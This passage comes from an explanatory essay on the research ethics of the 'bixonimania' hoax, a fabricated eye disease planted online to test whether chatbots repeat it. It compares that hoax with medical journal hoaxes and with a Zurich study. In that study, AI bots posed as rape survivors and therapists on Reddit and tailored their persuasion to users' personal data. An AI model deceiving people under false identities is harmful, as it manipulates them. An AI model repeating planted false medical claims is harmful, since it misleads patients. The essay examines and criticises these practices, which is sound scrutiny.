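The journal citation is both the hoax's most striking result and its clearest harm. It occurred only because the fake paper stayed online. A defender can fairly say that the citing authors had evidently not read the paper carefully, and that the journal also objected to two other references in its retraction notice. But the authors had not agreed to be tested, and they lost a publication based on 250 patients. It is not publicly known when Osmanovic Thunström learned of the citation or whether she told the journal,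 Cureus. The journal acted after Nature asked about the citation.

QOSHE reports that she decided to retract the papers and keep them somewhere private, accessible to curious people but not to crawlers. That would be sensible, and the report is some evidence that she wanted the papers taken down. But the server's notice does not mention a request from her, and the article appeared four days after the withdrawal.

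### Three earlier deceptions

In 1974 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published a letter about "cello scrotum", a skin irritation supposedly caused by playing the cello. Elaine Murphy, a doctor, had made it up, and her husband John signed the letter. They had read an earlier letter about "guitar nipple" and assumed it was a joke. Other authors repeated the claim over the years, and the Murphys confessed only in January 2009, after the BMJ had mentioned it again. Cellists hold the instrument between their knees, well away from the scrotum, so any reader who pictured this could have spotted the hoax.

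For April Fool's Day in 2006, the BMJ knowingly published a spoof about "motivational deficiency disorder", an extreme laziness that could be fatal because it reduced the motivation to breathe. The journalist Ray Moynihan coordinated the campaign, which featured a fictional neurologist named Leth Argos and a fictional drug called Indolebant. It made fun of disease mongering, the practice of presenting ordinary life as an illness in order to sell treatments.

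The third case is much closer to an experiment. According to the software developer Simon Willison, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Sen and colleagues report about 1,700 comments in 404 threads. The bots posed as people, including rape survivors and therapists, and tailored their arguments to what users had revealed about themselves online.

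| Case | Main harm or risk | Who knew | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello scrotum | A false condition in medical articles | The two authors | Nearly 35 years |
| Motivational deficiency disorder | A reader might miss the joke | The campaigners and the BMJ | The date gave it away |
| Zurich experiment | Manipulation by bots with false life stories | The researchers and an ethics committee | About a month after it ended |
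| Bixonimania | Delayed treatment, a false citation | The team and its advisers | Two years after the first post |

The motivational deficiency disorder hoax is the most defensible, because its publisher had agreed to it and readers could find out the truth the same day. The bixonimania team could have asked the management of Preprints.org to take part without telling the staff who screened submissions. Nothing indicates that it did, and Preprints.org treated the trial paper as an ordinary fabrication in its withdrawal notice.

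The cello scrotum hoax lasted far longer than bixonimania but was less dangerous. Far more people could believe they had bixonimania, because sore eyes and screen use are both common. The 1974 letter that made up cello scrotum also stayed in a journal that mostly doctors read, whereas a chatbot can repeat a false preprint's claims to a patient within a day.

The Zurich experiment was more intrusive because its bots argued with particular people and used their personal information, but its procedure was better in some ways. Swissinfo's *Swiss Reddit study on fake news stirs ethics debate* reports that the researchers had taken the project to their faculty's ethics committee in April 2024, as one of four planned studies. They also checked each comment before posting it, whereas Osmanovic Thunström's team could not screen what chatbots told people about bixonimania.

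The Zurich team nevertheless drew far more anger. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and that the forum's moderators asked for a public apology and disciplinary action. The university defended its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish their findings, and the university told Retraction Watch that the ethics committee intended to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

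The reactions must have differed partly because the Reddit users were better able to complain. They had a forum, moderators and a record of every comment. People who asked a chatbot about their eyes had none of these, and most would never have learned that they had been in a test. The lack of protest about bixonimania is therefore poor evidence that nobody minded.

### Could a closed copy of the web have given the same answer?

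Researchers could have answered some of the questions without releasing a fake disease online. They could have saved a large collection of real medical pages, added the four planted texts, and let a chatbot search only that collection. They could then have asked about pink eyelids thousands of times, with and without the planted texts, and counted how often the disease came up. This would have given the error rates that the live hoax lacks, with no risk to patients. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they added planted pages to real search results.

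A test on a closed web could not have checked the real screening and search ranking, because a private copy of Preprints.org has no screeners and a private search engine may rank pages differently from Bing. Only Microsoft could have run the complete Copilot system on a closed web in 2024, and a company has little reason to publicise an embarrassing result. Sen and colleagues describe the same conflict between isolation and realism in computer security, where researchers set up decoy systems to attract attackers. The more thoroughly they isolate a decoy, the less realistic it may look.

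A closed test could not have produced the Cureus citation. Researchers could ask volunteers to write a short article with a chatbot's help, see who cites a fake paper, and explain the trick the same day. But volunteers who know they are in a study may check their references more carefully than a busy author does.

These limits justify some kind of live test, but it didn't have to involve a plausible disease. Thomas Germain later showed with his hot-dog contest that a harmless lie can reveal how quickly chatbots pick up a new page. But companies may filter medical answers more strictly than answers about hot dogs, and Osmanovic Thunström wanted to know whether such a filter existed. She could have planted a medical-sounding name for something that nobody needs to treat, such as the ability to wiggle one's ears. A chatbot that called it a rare condition would have failed the same test, without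 the risk of telling someone with an infected eyelid to buy glasses.
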